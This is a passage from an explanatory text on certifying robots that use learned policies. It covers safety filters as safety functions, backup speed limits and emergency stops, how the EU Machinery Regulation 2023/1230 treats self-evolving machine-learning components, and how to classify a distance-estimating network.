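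This allows a learned policy to fill the same role as an ordinary robot program, which also does not count as a safety function. The filter does count as one if the safety case depends on it. A filter written in Python and running on the same computer as the network would be hard to justify at performance level d, however good its mathematics. A practical design keeps certified speed limits and emergency stops as a backup and uses the filter to prevent most of the situations that would trigger them.

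In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It allows learned components in safety functions but requires an independent body to assess those with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This rule does not seem to cover a learned policy that only proposes actions to a conventional filter, because the policy does not perform the safety function. The manufacturer must still show that the whole machine is safe, and a self-evolving controller must not take the machine beyond its defined task and range of movement.

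A network that measures distances for the filter is harder to classify. It contributes to a safety function, but it is debatable whether its behaviour is still "self-evolving" if the manufacturer fixes its parameters before sale. A manufacturer planning to use one should settle its classification with an assessment body before building the safety case.
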